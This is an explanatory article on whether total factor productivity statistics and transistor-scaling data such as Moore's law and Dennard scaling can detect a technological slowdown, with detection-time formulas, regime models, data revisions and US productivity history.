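# Can productivity and semiconductor scaling data detect a technological slowdown?

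## What is a technological slowdown, and what do the two kinds of data measure?

A technological slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate of what technology can do. Technology may still improve during a slowdown, but by a smaller percentage each year than before. Economists look for slowdowns in productivity statistics, which compare what an economy produces with the labor and machinery it uses. Engineers look for them in data on transistors, the microscopic electronic switches that make up computer chips. Chipmakers have been fitting more transistors onto a piece of silicon for more than sixty years, so these data provide an unusually long record of fairly steady improvement.

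AI has given the question of a technological slowdown more practical importance. Training an AI model requires chips to perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called training compute, and many forecasts of AI capability assume that training compute will keep growing at close to its recent pace. Forecasters would like early warning if it won't. Productivity and transistor data are obvious places to look for one, though neither measures technology itself.

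### Four meanings of "slowdown"

People who disagree about whether innovation has slowed often mean different things by "slowdown." The plainest meaning is that the frontier, the best technology available, improves at a lower rate. If the densest chips used to double their transistors per square millimeter every two years and now take three, growth at the frontier has dropped from about 41 percent a year to about 26 percent.

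Research productivity, the growth in a technology per unit of research effort, can fall even while the technology keeps improving at the same rate, if the number of researchers keeps growing. Semiconductors are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019), a broad survey of ways to measure progress, cites its finding that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A chart of transistor density does not show this increase in researchers.

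The speed at which existing technology spreads also matters for dating a slowdown. Cowen and Southwood cite average delays across countries between invention and adoption of 130 years for the spindle of 1779, 46 for the telegraph, 14 for the cell phone and 6 for the internet. Diffusion has apparently sped up, though countries still differ in how intensively they use a technology once they have it. They point out that output gains in 2018 may come from what people learned in 2004 or even 1983, so the spread of old inventions could sustain an economy's growth for years after progress at the frontier had slowed.

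Finally, income can grow more slowly. The economist Robert Gordon, whom the survey quotes, put US economic growth at 3.2 percent a year for 1970–2006 and 1.4 percent for 2006–2016. But income also depends on things other than technology. Norway's output per person is typically 20 to 30 percent higher than Sweden's and Denmark's because Norway has oil, not because it has better technology. Slower workforce growth also lowers total economic growth, even if technology keeps improving at the same rate.

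Strictly speaking, a technological slowdown means only slower growth at the frontier. Productivity statistics combine that growth with the spread of existing technology and many other factors. Transistor statistics isolate one frontier but leave out the cost of advancing it.

### Falling growth and a falling level

Slower growth is also easy to confuse with a one-time loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) explains that a one-time improvement in skills or equipment raises productivity once, and only sustained improvement raises its growth rate. By the same logic, a one-time loss lowers productivity once but doesn't slow its later growth.

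Two hypothetical economies each start with productivity at 100 and growing 2 percent a year. A crisis knocks productivity in the first 5 percent below its old path, after which growth resumes at 2 percent. The second has no crisis or other visible event, but its growth rate falls to 1 percent and stays there. Five years later the two are almost level, at about 104.9 and 105.1. After 35 years the first is at 190 and the second at 142. The first is still 5 percent below its old path, while the second is 29 percent below and falling further behind.

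Only the second loss can be a technological slowdown, and only if technology caused it. The two cases are hardest to tell apart in the early years, when a warning would be most useful. Actual figures also fluctuate by more than the one percentage point a year that separates these two growth rates, so it takes many years of data to distinguish them statistically.

### Growth accounting

The simplest productivity statistic is labor productivity, real output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but it also rises when a firm buys each worker a second machine of the same type. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to remove that effect. Its growth is the part of output growth left over after accounting for the growth of labor and capital.

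The derivation is short. Suppose that an economy's output Y depends on its capital K and its labor L:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Here F describes how output responds to capital (machines) and labor (workers), and A is the efficiency with which the economy combines them. Small increases in A, capital and labor each raise output, and their effects add up. Output growth therefore equals the growth of A, plus the growth of capital times the percentage by which 1 percent more capital raises output, plus the corresponding term for labor.

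Nobody observes those two percentages directly. Economists substitute shares of income. In a competitive market a firm keeps adding machines until the last one contributes just what it costs, so if capital receives a third of all income, 1 percent more capital should add about a third of a percent to output. If, in addition, doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, the two shares sum to one. Rearranging gives the standard formula:

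TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

Suppose output and capital each grow 3 percent in a year, labor grows 1.5 percent, and the capital share is one third. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth (a third of 3) and labor for another (two thirds of 1.5). The remaining 1 point is TFP growth.

The same numbers also split labor productivity. Suppose the 1.5 percent growth in labor consists of 1 percent more hours and a 0.5 percent gain in labor quality, because the workforce has become more educated or experienced. Output per hour then grew 2 percent. Capital per hour grew 2 percent as well, and a third of that, 0.67 points, is the contribution of capital deepening, meaning growth in the capital available per hour of work. Labor quality contributes two thirds of 0.5, or 0.33 points. TFP supplies the remaining 1 point:

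labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital deepening + labor quality

with the last two terms weighted by capital's and labor's shares.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output of US private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital grew 2.7 percent and labor 1.1 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent. Labor productivity, or output per hour, grew 2.2 percent. TFP contributed 0.8 points of that, capital deepening 0.9 and labor quality 0.4 (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). More than half of the gain in output per hour therefore came from more equipment and better-qualified workers.

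Because TFP is a remainder, every error in the other terms ends up in it. If capital in the round-number example had actually grown 4 percent, TFP growth would have been 0.67 percent instead of 1, with no change in technology. In December 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, after better source data showed slightly more output and slightly fewer inputs.

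The Bureau also says that technology is only part of the remainder. The rest includes gains from larger scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms, as well as changes in how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. In a recession, for example, a factory may keep its staff but run one shift instead of two. Output falls while the counted inputs hardly change, so TFP drops even though the factory's technology is the same. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a quarterly series from a regional branch of the US central bank, includes a version that corrects for this by estimating changes in workers' effort and in the number of hours capital is used. This utilization-adjusted TFP is a closer measure of technology, but it still doesn't correct for shifts of resources between industries or for imperfect competition, which would undermine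 the use of income shares.

Some technology never shows up in TFP. Cowen and Southwood give the example of a new painkiller that lets more people come to work, which raises output but appears in the accounts as more labor. When a hospital equips its surgeons with tablet computers, the accounts at first record more capital. The second example matters for computing because better chips mostly reach the rest of the economy inside equipment that firms buy. If these biases stay constant, TFP can still show a change in the pace of technology even when its level is wrong. Cowen and Southwood doubt that they stay constant, since economies keep investing more in education and intangible capital.

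### What engineers count

Semiconductor progress is easier to measure than productivity because transistors are physical objects that can be counted. Transistor count is the number of transistors on a whole chip, and transistor density is the number per square millimeter. A manufacturer can raise the count without raising the density by making a bigger chip. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as N2 from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Node names used to state a physical length on the chip but no longer do, so regular releases of newly named nodes are poor evidence that transistors are shrinking steadily.

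Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Gordon Moore was directing research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. Past some point, though, complicated chips fail so often in manufacture that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, and he expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points.

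Moore's 1965 projection held up well enough that ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could separate the growth into its sources. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reports that chip complexity had increased about 65,000 times since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface.

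This is growth accounting applied to transistors, and the residual is larger than either of the measured inputs. Moore could estimate how much further the residual could grow, which an economist can't do with TFP, because he knew what it physically consisted of. The best memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as possible, so cleverer design could add perhaps another factor of four. He expected chip area and line width to continue their trends, and therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade. Growth would fall from 100 percent a year to 41 percent, or from about a thousandfold per decade to 32-fold. The version of Moore's law that most people quote today, a doubling every two years, was originally this forecast of a slowdown.

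The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry adopted it as a schedule and set its engineers to meet it. Since companies spend money to stay on the trend, it can continue even when progress has become harder, which makes it hard to use for detecting a slowdown.

### Dennard scaling

More transistors are useful only if the chip can run them without overheating. For about three decades, shrinking the transistors was enough to prevent this. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effects of reducing a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage by the same factor. Halving them all produces a transistor that takes up a quarter of the area, switches twice as fast and uses a quarter of the power. Four of the new transistors therefore fit in the space of one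 old one and give off the same total heat. They tested the rule by building devices that differed in scale by a factor of five, whose electrical behavior matched closely when plotted on rescaled axes.

They also found the exception that eventually ended it: the voltage range over which a transistor goes from on to off depends on temperature and does not shrink with the device. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially if the switching voltage is lowered too far. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometer generation. At the same voltage and clock speed, a transistor with half the dimensions uses half the power in a quarter of the area, so each square millimeter produces twice the heat.

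The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, chips could not have kept gaining transistors for decades because they would eventually have melted. This is true of chips that run everything at full speed. After the mid-2000s, manufacturers kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds roughly constant, splitting processors into several cores and leaving parts of a chip idle.

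The episode is a warning about density as a measure. Something real slowed in the mid-2000s: the speed of a single processor, which had been improving rapidly and which ordinary software depended on. Anyone watching only transistor density would have missed it. (Whether density itself has slowed since then depends on which measure one uses.)

### From transistor to AI capability

Several steps link transistors to what an AI model can do, and factors other than transistor technology affect each one.

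| Link | What people measure there | What else moves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor | Density, process node | Type of circuit, naming of nodes |
| Chip | Transistor count, operations per second | Chip size, design, numerical precision |
| Price-performance | Operations per second per dollar, chip price indexes | Profit margins, shortages |
| Spending | Outlays on chips and data centers | Profits, credit, expectations |
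| Training compute | Estimated total operations per model | Length of training, how fully the chips are in use |
| Capability | Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizon | Algorithms, training data |

The two capability measures come from the research organizations Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI's index combines results from many AI tests into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate.

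The total number of operations in a training run equals operations per second per dollar, times dollars, times seconds of training, less whatever is lost while chips sit idle. Growth in price-performance and growth in spending therefore multiply. In a hypothetical case where price-performance improves 40 percent a year and spending on a training run doubles, compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If price-performance growth halves to 20 percent, compute still grows 2.4-fold. If price-performance growth stays at 40 percent but spending is flat, compute grows only 1.4-fold. Even a severe slowdown in chip progress could therefore be hard to see in training compute while budgets are rising fast, and growth in training compute could slow abruptly while chips keep improving at the same rate.

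TFP has no row in the table. It covers the whole economy, and AI can affect it only after firms have bought the technology, reorganized their work around it and produced more with the same inputs. Cheaper computing also enters the productivity accounts earlier, as capital deepening, when firms buy the equipment. Transistor density is therefore at the start of the chain, and TFP is somewhere beyond its end. Training compute lies between them, and neither measures it.

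### A survey that used both

Cowen and Southwood's survey examines both kinds of data together. They consider TFP probably the best economic measure of scientific progress, and its growth in the US has slowed. It often grew 2 to 3 percent a year in the 1920s and 1930s, compared with 1 to 1.5 percent in more recent times. They also judge that Moore's law has definitely slowed, with a four-year cycle arguably replacing the two-year one after 2014. They find signs of a slowdown in patents, crop yields and life expectancy too.

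They conclude that measures of progress per person, or per researcher, mostly look weaker than they used to. Measures of total progress usually look healthy, because there are far more scientists than before, each innovation reaches more people, and the world economy has been growing 3 to 4 percent a year, faster than in earlier centuries. The answer to the title's question then depends on how much weight one gives each kind of measure.

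The pessimistic half is probably less well supported than the length of the list suggests. Economic growth, labor productivity and TFP share most of their underlying data, so a fall in all three is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Moore's law is separate evidence, but it fits poorly under the per-person heading because transistor density measures a technological frontier directly, without dividing by the number of people. According to the survey, many industry observers expected chips to stop shrinking by about 2021. Manufacturers have introduced further nodes since then, so that prediction was wrong, or at least early.

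The optimistic half has a different weakness. Much of the growth in world output came from diffusion, as countries such as China and India adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. Cowen and Southwood anticipate this objection and reply that working out how to reform a large economy is itself a kind of new knowledge, one that no other country has managed to copy from China. That may be a fair point about human progress in general, but the totals are not much help in judging whether the best available technology is improving as fast as it did ten years ago.

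## How long must a productivity slowdown last before the figures show it?

Productivity growth varies so much from one quarter to the next that a change in its average is hard to see. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, utilization-adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at an annual rate of 2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Swings of this size are mostly noise, not changes in technology, so an economist looking for a slowdown has to average over enough quarters to see a change in the underlying rate. A short formula gives a rough estimate of how many years that takes.

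### Signal and noise

Suppose that TFP used to grow at a known average rate, and that growth in any single year differs from that average by a random amount. The standard deviation, σ, measures the typical size of these differences. If they follow a bell curve, growth is within one σ of the average in about two thirds of years. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel, so an average over n years has a standard deviation of σ/√n. That is half of σ for a four-year average and a quarter of σ for a sixteen-year average.

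An economist who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm should announce a change only if the new average lies at least 1.96 of these smaller standard deviations from the old one. A real fall of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance is as likely to make the fall look smaller as larger. To catch a slowdown 80 percent of the time, its true size has to exceed the threshold by a further 0.84 standard deviations. With Δ for the fall in the growth rate, the requirement is

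Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² = 7.84 × σ² / Δ²

A slowdown half as large therefore takes four times as long to detect. (An economist who tests only for slowdowns and ignores accelerations can use 1.64 in place of 1.96, which shortens the wait by about a fifth.)

The US slowdown of the mid-2000s is a good test case because it was large. In *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, Murray (2017) estimates that TFP growth in private business fell from 1.75 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.51 percent in 2004–2015, a drop of 1.24 points. If σ is 1.5 points, the formula gives 11 to 12 years to detect a slowdown of that size and about 70 years to detect one of half a point.

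The actual scatter is probably somewhat larger than 1.5 points. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports a standard deviation for annual TFP growth of 1.7 points in the latest figures and 1.2 points in the figures as first published. *Learning about Regime Change* (Foerster and Matthes, 2021) gives a standard deviation of 3.38 points for quarterly utilization-adjusted growth, expressed at an annual rate. It found no correlation between one quarter and the next, so the standard deviation of a four-quarter average should be half as large, or about 1.7 points. In its estimates, the noise also alternates between calmer periods, equivalent to about 1.3 points a year, and rougher periods, equivalent to about 1.9. Recent decades have mostly been calmer.

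| Yearly scatter (σ), points | Years to detect a fall of 1.24 points | Years to detect a fall of 0.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 9 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 11–12 | 71 |
| 1.7 | 15 | 91 |
| 1.9 | 18 | 113 |

A half-point slowdown would leave TFP about 22 percent lower after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. With σ at 1.7, the test would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting the slowdown by then.

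A slowdown shows up sooner in labor productivity. In Murray's figures, labor productivity growth in the business sector fell from 3.22 to 1.33 percent a year between the same two periods, a drop of 1.89 points. Goto and colleagues put the yearly scatter in this growth at about 1.5 points. With these values, the formula gives a detection time of only five years. But labor productivity growth also includes capital deepening, so it is less informative about technology.

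### What lengthens the wait

The formula treats the old average as known, but economists have to estimate it from a limited number of noisy years too. If both periods are equally long, the added uncertainty means that each must last twice as long as the formula says, or about 29 years for the mid-2000s slowdown with σ at 1.7. The two periods lasted nine and eleven years. The fall of 1.24 points is about 1.6 standard deviations of the difference between two such averages, short of the 1.96 that the test requires. The largest US slowdown of recent decades therefore fails a conventional test that compares only these two TFP averages if σ is 1.7, and passes narrowly if σ is 1.3.

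Yearly misses may also be correlated. Business cycles last several years, so a weak year often follows another weak year, and five such years provide less information than five independent ones. In the cycle that Goto and colleagues estimate for ordinary TFP, adjacent years have a correlation of about 0.37. Allowing for that cycle lengthens the wait by a little over half. Foerster and Matthes found no such correlation, presumably because the quarterly series they use already corrects for utilization.

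Finally, the date on which a slowdown starts is not known in advance. A structural break test tries many possible dates, splits the series at each one, and keeps the date where separate averages for the periods before and after fit the data best. The most common version, by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, can look for several breaks at once. Trying many dates makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. For a single break at an unknown date, it is roughly 3 standard deviations instead of 1.96, which nearly doubles the time needed to detect a slowdown.

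Guessing when a slowdown began does not solve the problem, because a wrong guess can hide the slowdown. Murray describes a 2011 comparison of Canada and the United States by Michael-John Almon and Jianmin Tang that split the data at 2000 and found that US productivity growth was higher after that year. Both periods mixed fast and slow years, so the slowdown did not show in the averages.

Break tests give inconsistent results even for well-known episodes. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, tested more than fifty years of US labor productivity for a single break. For business outside farming, the p-value was about 10 percent, meaning that a series with no break would produce evidence this strong about one time in ten. For business including farming, it was about 1 percent. A single break is hard to detect in these data because growth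 fell and then recovered. Murray lists eleven studies with formal tests for the 1990s or 2000s and notes the same difference between the two sectors. Tests on the whole business sector usually find an acceleration around 1995, while tests on nonfarm business often find no break unless they first remove the business cycle.

Only one of the eleven studies, by the economist John Fernald, tested TFP, and it dated the slowdown to early 2005. For labor productivity, it found a break at the end of 2003 when it measured output as total spending, and in early 2006 when it used total income, although the two totals should in principle be equal. That two-year difference would matter a great deal to someone hoping for an early warning.

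Break tests also assume a sudden change, so they have little power to detect a slow decline in growth. Models that let average growth drift produce a more gradual history. In one study in Murray's survey, the trend in labor productivity rises throughout the 1990s, slowly at first and faster after 1995, and levels off at the end of 2003.

### Models with two growth regimes

A regime-switching model gives the probability that the economy is in a low-growth regime in each quarter, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Foerster and Matthes assume that quarterly TFP growth equals one of two averages, one for each regime, plus noise, with a small chance each quarter of switching regimes. Nobody can observe which regime applies, so they find the averages, noise levels and switching chances that make the historical figures most likely, then calculate the probability of each regime in each quarter. They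 estimate that growth averages 0.50 percent a year in the low regime and 1.95 percent in the high one, and that each regime lasts between 15 and 20 years on average.

Each new figure changes the probability of the low-growth regime according to how much more likely that figure is in one regime than in the other. With quarterly noise of 3.38 points, the change is never large. Suppose that both regimes are equally likely and TFP then does not grow for a quarter. Zero growth is only about 17 percent more likely in the low-growth regime, so the probability of that regime rises from 50 to 54 percent. If growth were instead exactly 0.5 percent every quarter, the probability would take about six years to rise from 50 to 90 percent. That calculation ignores the chance of a switch back to high growth in the meantime, which slows the rise further.

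The evidence for two growth rates is rather weak. Once the model allows for calm and rough periods, adding a second growth rate requires three more parameters and improves the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 2 points. A common rule of thumb calls for an improvement of at least one point per parameter, or 3 points here. Foerster and Matthes still prefer two rates because that version fits best once they build it into a full model of the economy. The model is also slow to detect a change. Using only data up to each quarter, it did not place the economy in the high-growth regime until around 2000, roughly four years after the usual date for the start of the 1990s acceleration.

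A model with only two average growth rates cannot show a slowdown below the lower one. Most estimates put the United States in the low regime for most of the period since 2005. If average growth then fell from 0.5 percent to zero, the estimated probability of the low regime would move closer to 100 percent, but the output would not show that growth had worsened.

### Using consumption and pay

Looking at other series that should share the same trend can shorten the wait. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) uses two, pay and consumption, based on standard growth theory. In that theory, labor's share of income is roughly constant, so hourly pay should eventually grow as fast as productivity. Households that expect higher incomes should also consume more. Output, pay and consumption, each divided by hours worked, should therefore have the same long-run growth rate, though their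 short-run fluctuations differ. A rise in productivity growth that also appears in pay and consumption is more likely to last than one that appears in productivity alone.

Their model has two growth regimes about 1.5 percentage points apart and a separate business-cycle component, which a fourth series, hours worked, helps identify. With only productivity and hours, the probability of a high-growth regime was still around 50 percent in 2002, six years into the acceleration. The full model, which adds pay and consumption, put it at 69 percent with data to the end of 1998, above 90 percent with data to the first quarter of 1999, and above 95 percent by the end of that year. Pay helped more than consumption over the whole period, though consumption gave the stronger signal in the most recent years.

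The faster model also produced more false alarms. Its probability of a return to high growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With hindsight, the same model's probability for those dates is 10 percent or less. The false alarms were usually caused by recoveries from recessions, when productivity grows faster for a while as firms put idle workers and machines back to work. A forecaster who had waited for 90 percent would have ignored all three and still caught the real acceleration in early 1999.

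Kahn and Rich acknowledge that this was not a true real-time test, because they estimated the model on the entire sample and used revised data. The extra series are also not fully independent evidence, since an error in the price index used to adjust for inflation would affect several of them. If labor's share of income falls, pay grows more slowly than productivity, which the model would treat as evidence of a slower trend.

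A later update, the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), removed one of these weaknesses by running the model on the data sets as they existed at the time. The estimated probability of high growth had clearly risen with the data available in August 1998, and it almost matched the later estimate with the data from August 1999. The model dates the slowdown to 2005. The probability had clearly fallen with the August 2006 data and almost matched the later estimate with the August 2007 data. The model therefore detected both changes within about two years. The formula for TFP would suggest a much longer wait, but this result is for labor productivity, and the model also uses data on pay and consumption. The 2005 case is more convincing because Kahn and Rich already knew about the 1990s acceleration when they designed the model.

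The update reports several false signals as well, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

### Revisions and hindsight

Economists have only preliminary figures in the years when a warning would help. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, give two reasons why first estimates of productivity are worse than those of output or employment. First, output and inputs usually rise together, so the difference between their growth rates is small and any error is large in comparison. Suppose that output grows 3 percent and inputs 2 percent, leaving TFP growth of 1 percent. If output growth is later revised to 3.3 percent and input growth is unchanged, the estimate of output growth rises by a tenth and that of TFP growth by almost a third. Second, revisions to output and inputs are less closely correlated than output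 and inputs themselves, which limits how much the errors offset each other.

In the data that Goto and colleagues collected, the estimate of a year's TFP growth typically changes by about 0.7 percentage points between its first release and its latest, which is more than half of the entire mid-2000s slowdown. After the first five years, the estimate still typically changes by about 0.4 points. *Lessons From the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* also found substantial late revisions across a range of productivity measures.

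Goto and colleagues found that better first estimates would help only a little. Their model estimates the trend while allowing for revisions, so it can separate the value of better data from the value of more years of data. Suppose an economist wants to know trend TFP growth in a particular year and has data only up to the year before. Once that year's fully revised figures are available, 78 percent of the initial uncertainty (measured as a variance) remains. After about twelve more years of data, 36 percent remains. For labor productivity, the corresponding figures are 67 and 26 percent. Most of the improvement comes from observing productivity in later years, so statistical agencies cannot speed it up.

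Their real-time estimates of the trend lag behind turning points by a few years, and around recessions they sometimes move when later estimates, which use more data, do not. The real-time estimates stabilize after about five years.

Official judgments about the trend can change much later than that. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, first put trend TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2 percent. It later cut the figure to 0.6 percent, then raised it to 3.0 percent in 2021. The official estimate of actual growth in 2010 stayed near 3 percent throughout, but the CBO changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary recovery from the recession. It also lowered its trend figure for 2008 from 1.2 percent to below zero.

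### The 1970s slowdown

Three turning points in US productivity growth since the Second World War illustrate these problems. Economists now date the first to about 1973. According to the Cleveland Fed, labor productivity in nonfarm business grew 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996.

Edge and colleagues traced how the president's Council of Economic Advisers revised its estimate of trend productivity growth for the whole economy during the 1970s. The estimate fell from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. The last figure was about right, but it came six years after the slowdown began. Some prominent economists were still optimistic in 1977, and academics reached a consensus only at the end of the decade. Even with modern data, statistical models do not detect the slowdown much sooner. *The Highs and Lows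 of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) describes a regime model in which the probability of low growth starts to rise in the late 1960s but reaches 90 percent only around 1980.

According to the conventional account, which Kahn and Rich repeat, the delay led policymakers to overestimate how much the economy could produce and to keep interest rates too low, which contributed to the decade's inflation.

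Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the way economists revised their views. Every year, the forecaster compares actual productivity growth with the existing estimate of the trend and moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (actual growth − old estimate)

This is a basic form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy observations. The best value of λ depends on how much the trend moves relative to the noise. The paper's main version uses 0.115, so when growth differs from the estimate by one percentage point, the estimate moves by about a tenth of a point. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate takes between five and six years to cover half the distance to the new rate and about thirteen to cover four fifths.

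With a higher λ, the estimate adjusts faster but also reacts to more noise. With λ at about 0.22, the estimate would have dropped to 1.9 percent in 1971 and returned to 2.8 percent by 1973, a false alarm just before the real slowdown. By 1975 it would have been at 1.3 percent, close to the true rate and four years ahead of the Council. An economist at the time had no good way to know that the second drop deserved more attention than the first. The data also do not settle which λ to use. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the range of plausible values includes zero, which would mean the trend never changes.

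### The 1990s acceleration

Most studies date the return to faster growth to the end of 1995, though some put it as late as 1997 or 1998. This time the first published figures were misleading. Edge and colleagues compared the data available each January with the official forecasts of long-run labor productivity growth.

| Year of publication | CBO estimate of trend (%) | Council estimate of trend (%) | Growth in 1996, as then published (%) |
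| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | – |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

In January 1997 the figures showed that productivity growth had slowed in the previous two years. An economist who trusted them had no reason to suspect an acceleration, and the CBO's estimate of the trend was slightly lower than in 1995. Two years later, revisions had raised the estimate of productivity growth for 1996 from 0.7 to 2.5 percent. Late in 1999 the statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised GDP growth for 1995–1998 by another 0.2 percentage points a year. Most of the increase in the official forecasts came within months of that change.

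Data revisions change the estimates that the simple updating rule produces. With the figures available at the time, its estimates closely track the forecasts, including their dip in 1997. The revised figures show no slump in the middle of the decade, and with them the rule's estimates rise fairly steadily from 1998. Some figures were later revised down, however. Growth in 2000 was first reported as 4.4 percent, but by 2004 the figure had been cut to 2.8 percent.

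Even with corrected data, the acceleration would have been hard to recognize in its first two years. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster reran their regime model using only data up to 1997. With the full history, the model places the late 1990s firmly in a high-growth regime on both labor productivity and TFP. With the shorter data, the probability of high growth was rising in 1996 and 1997 on both measures, more strongly for labor productivity, but neither result was conclusive.

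The two runs differ only because of hindsight. When the model assesses 1995 using the full history, the calculation includes the strong growth of the following years. Even the rerun uses better data than were available at the time, because Abdelrahman and Foerster used today's revised figures for 1996 and 1997. Someone running the model in January 1997 would have entered 0.7 percent for labor productivity growth in 1996. Abdelrahman and Foerster point out that the model's mixed readings for 2025 resemble those of the rerun, but a pattern that appeared before one boom can also appear before a temporary upturn, as the false alarms in Kahn and Rich's model show.

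### The mid-2000s slowdown

Murray reports a consensus that trend growth fell at the end of 2004. The first signs appeared within three years, and the Cleveland Fed's test shows that Kahn and Rich's model had detected the change by August 2007.

The recession then obscured the slowdown. Firms cut hours much faster than their output fell, and labor productivity grew 3.25 percent a year between 2008 and 2010, even on the revised figures that Murray uses. The growth rates published for those years before August 2011 were higher still, and Murray reports that Kahn and Rich's model, run on the older figures, showed only a very short slowdown in the mid-2000s. After the August 2011 revision lowered growth for 2008–2010, the same model put the economy in the low-growth regime continuously since 2004. A forecaster who relied on it would have received a correct warning in 2007, had reason to withdraw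 it by early 2011, and had to reinstate it a few months later. "Within two years" is therefore true only of the first warning.

Nearly ten years after the accepted date of the break, experts looking at the same series still disagreed about when growth had slowed. Fernald argued that productivity had slowed before the recession, which would rule out the financial crisis as the cause. The economist Brad DeLong disagreed, pointing out that in Fernald's own series, potential output grew 3.2 percent a year from early 2003 to the end of 2007 and only 1.45 percent after that, so the big change seemed to come with the recession (DeLong 2014). The two were partly talking about different things, because potential output also depends on the growth of the workforce and the capital stock.

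Official forecasts also changed slowly. Federal Reserve policymakers lowered their projection of long-run GDP growth from 2.5 percent in January 2012 to 2.3 percent by the end of that year and 2.2 percent in September 2014. These projections cover the whole economy, so slower workforce growth may explain part of the decline. The CBO consistently overestimated productivity growth in the 2010s, according to a passage from *The Economist* reprinted by Human Progress.

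The Council took about six years from the accepted start of the 1970s slowdown to recognize its full size. Counted the same way, official forecasts took four or five years to reflect the 1990s acceleration, and opinion took seven to ten years to settle on the mid-2000s slowdown. Labor productivity growth changed by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points each time, according to the Cleveland Fed's averages. With a yearly scatter of 1.5 points, the formula gives nine or ten years to detect a change of that size, so economists recognized the first two changes sooner than the formula implies.

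They managed this mainly by accepting weaker evidence than a 5 percent test requires. That worked in these cases, but looking only at turning points that proved real makes the approach easy to overrate. Anyone who had accepted equally weak evidence in 1977, 1986 or 1992 could have announced an acceleration that did not happen.

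## When measured productivity slows, has technology slowed?

More years of data reduce the noise in TFP growth, but they don't show why its average changed. Because TFP is a remainder, influences other than technology can move it. A constant error in growth cancels out when economists compare two periods, so these influences distort the size of a slowdown only when their effect on growth changes. A one-time change lowers growth only while it is happening, but it can take years to spread across a whole economy.

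### How hard workers and machines are used

When demand falls, firms use their workers and machines less intensively, so TFP drops even if technology hasn't changed. In a recovery, firms use them more intensively, which raises TFP and can hide a real slowdown in technology.

Official statistics don't record effort, and they rarely record how long machines run. The economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found a way to estimate both from hours per worker, which official statistics do include. Fernald (2014) explains the reasoning in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*. A firm that needs more output next month can't cheaply hire staff or build a plant by then, but it can ask its workers to work longer or harder, or run its machines for an extra shift. Relying on only one of these soon becomes expensive, so a firm that wants to keep costs down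 does some of each. So when hours per worker rise, effort and machine hours have probably risen too.

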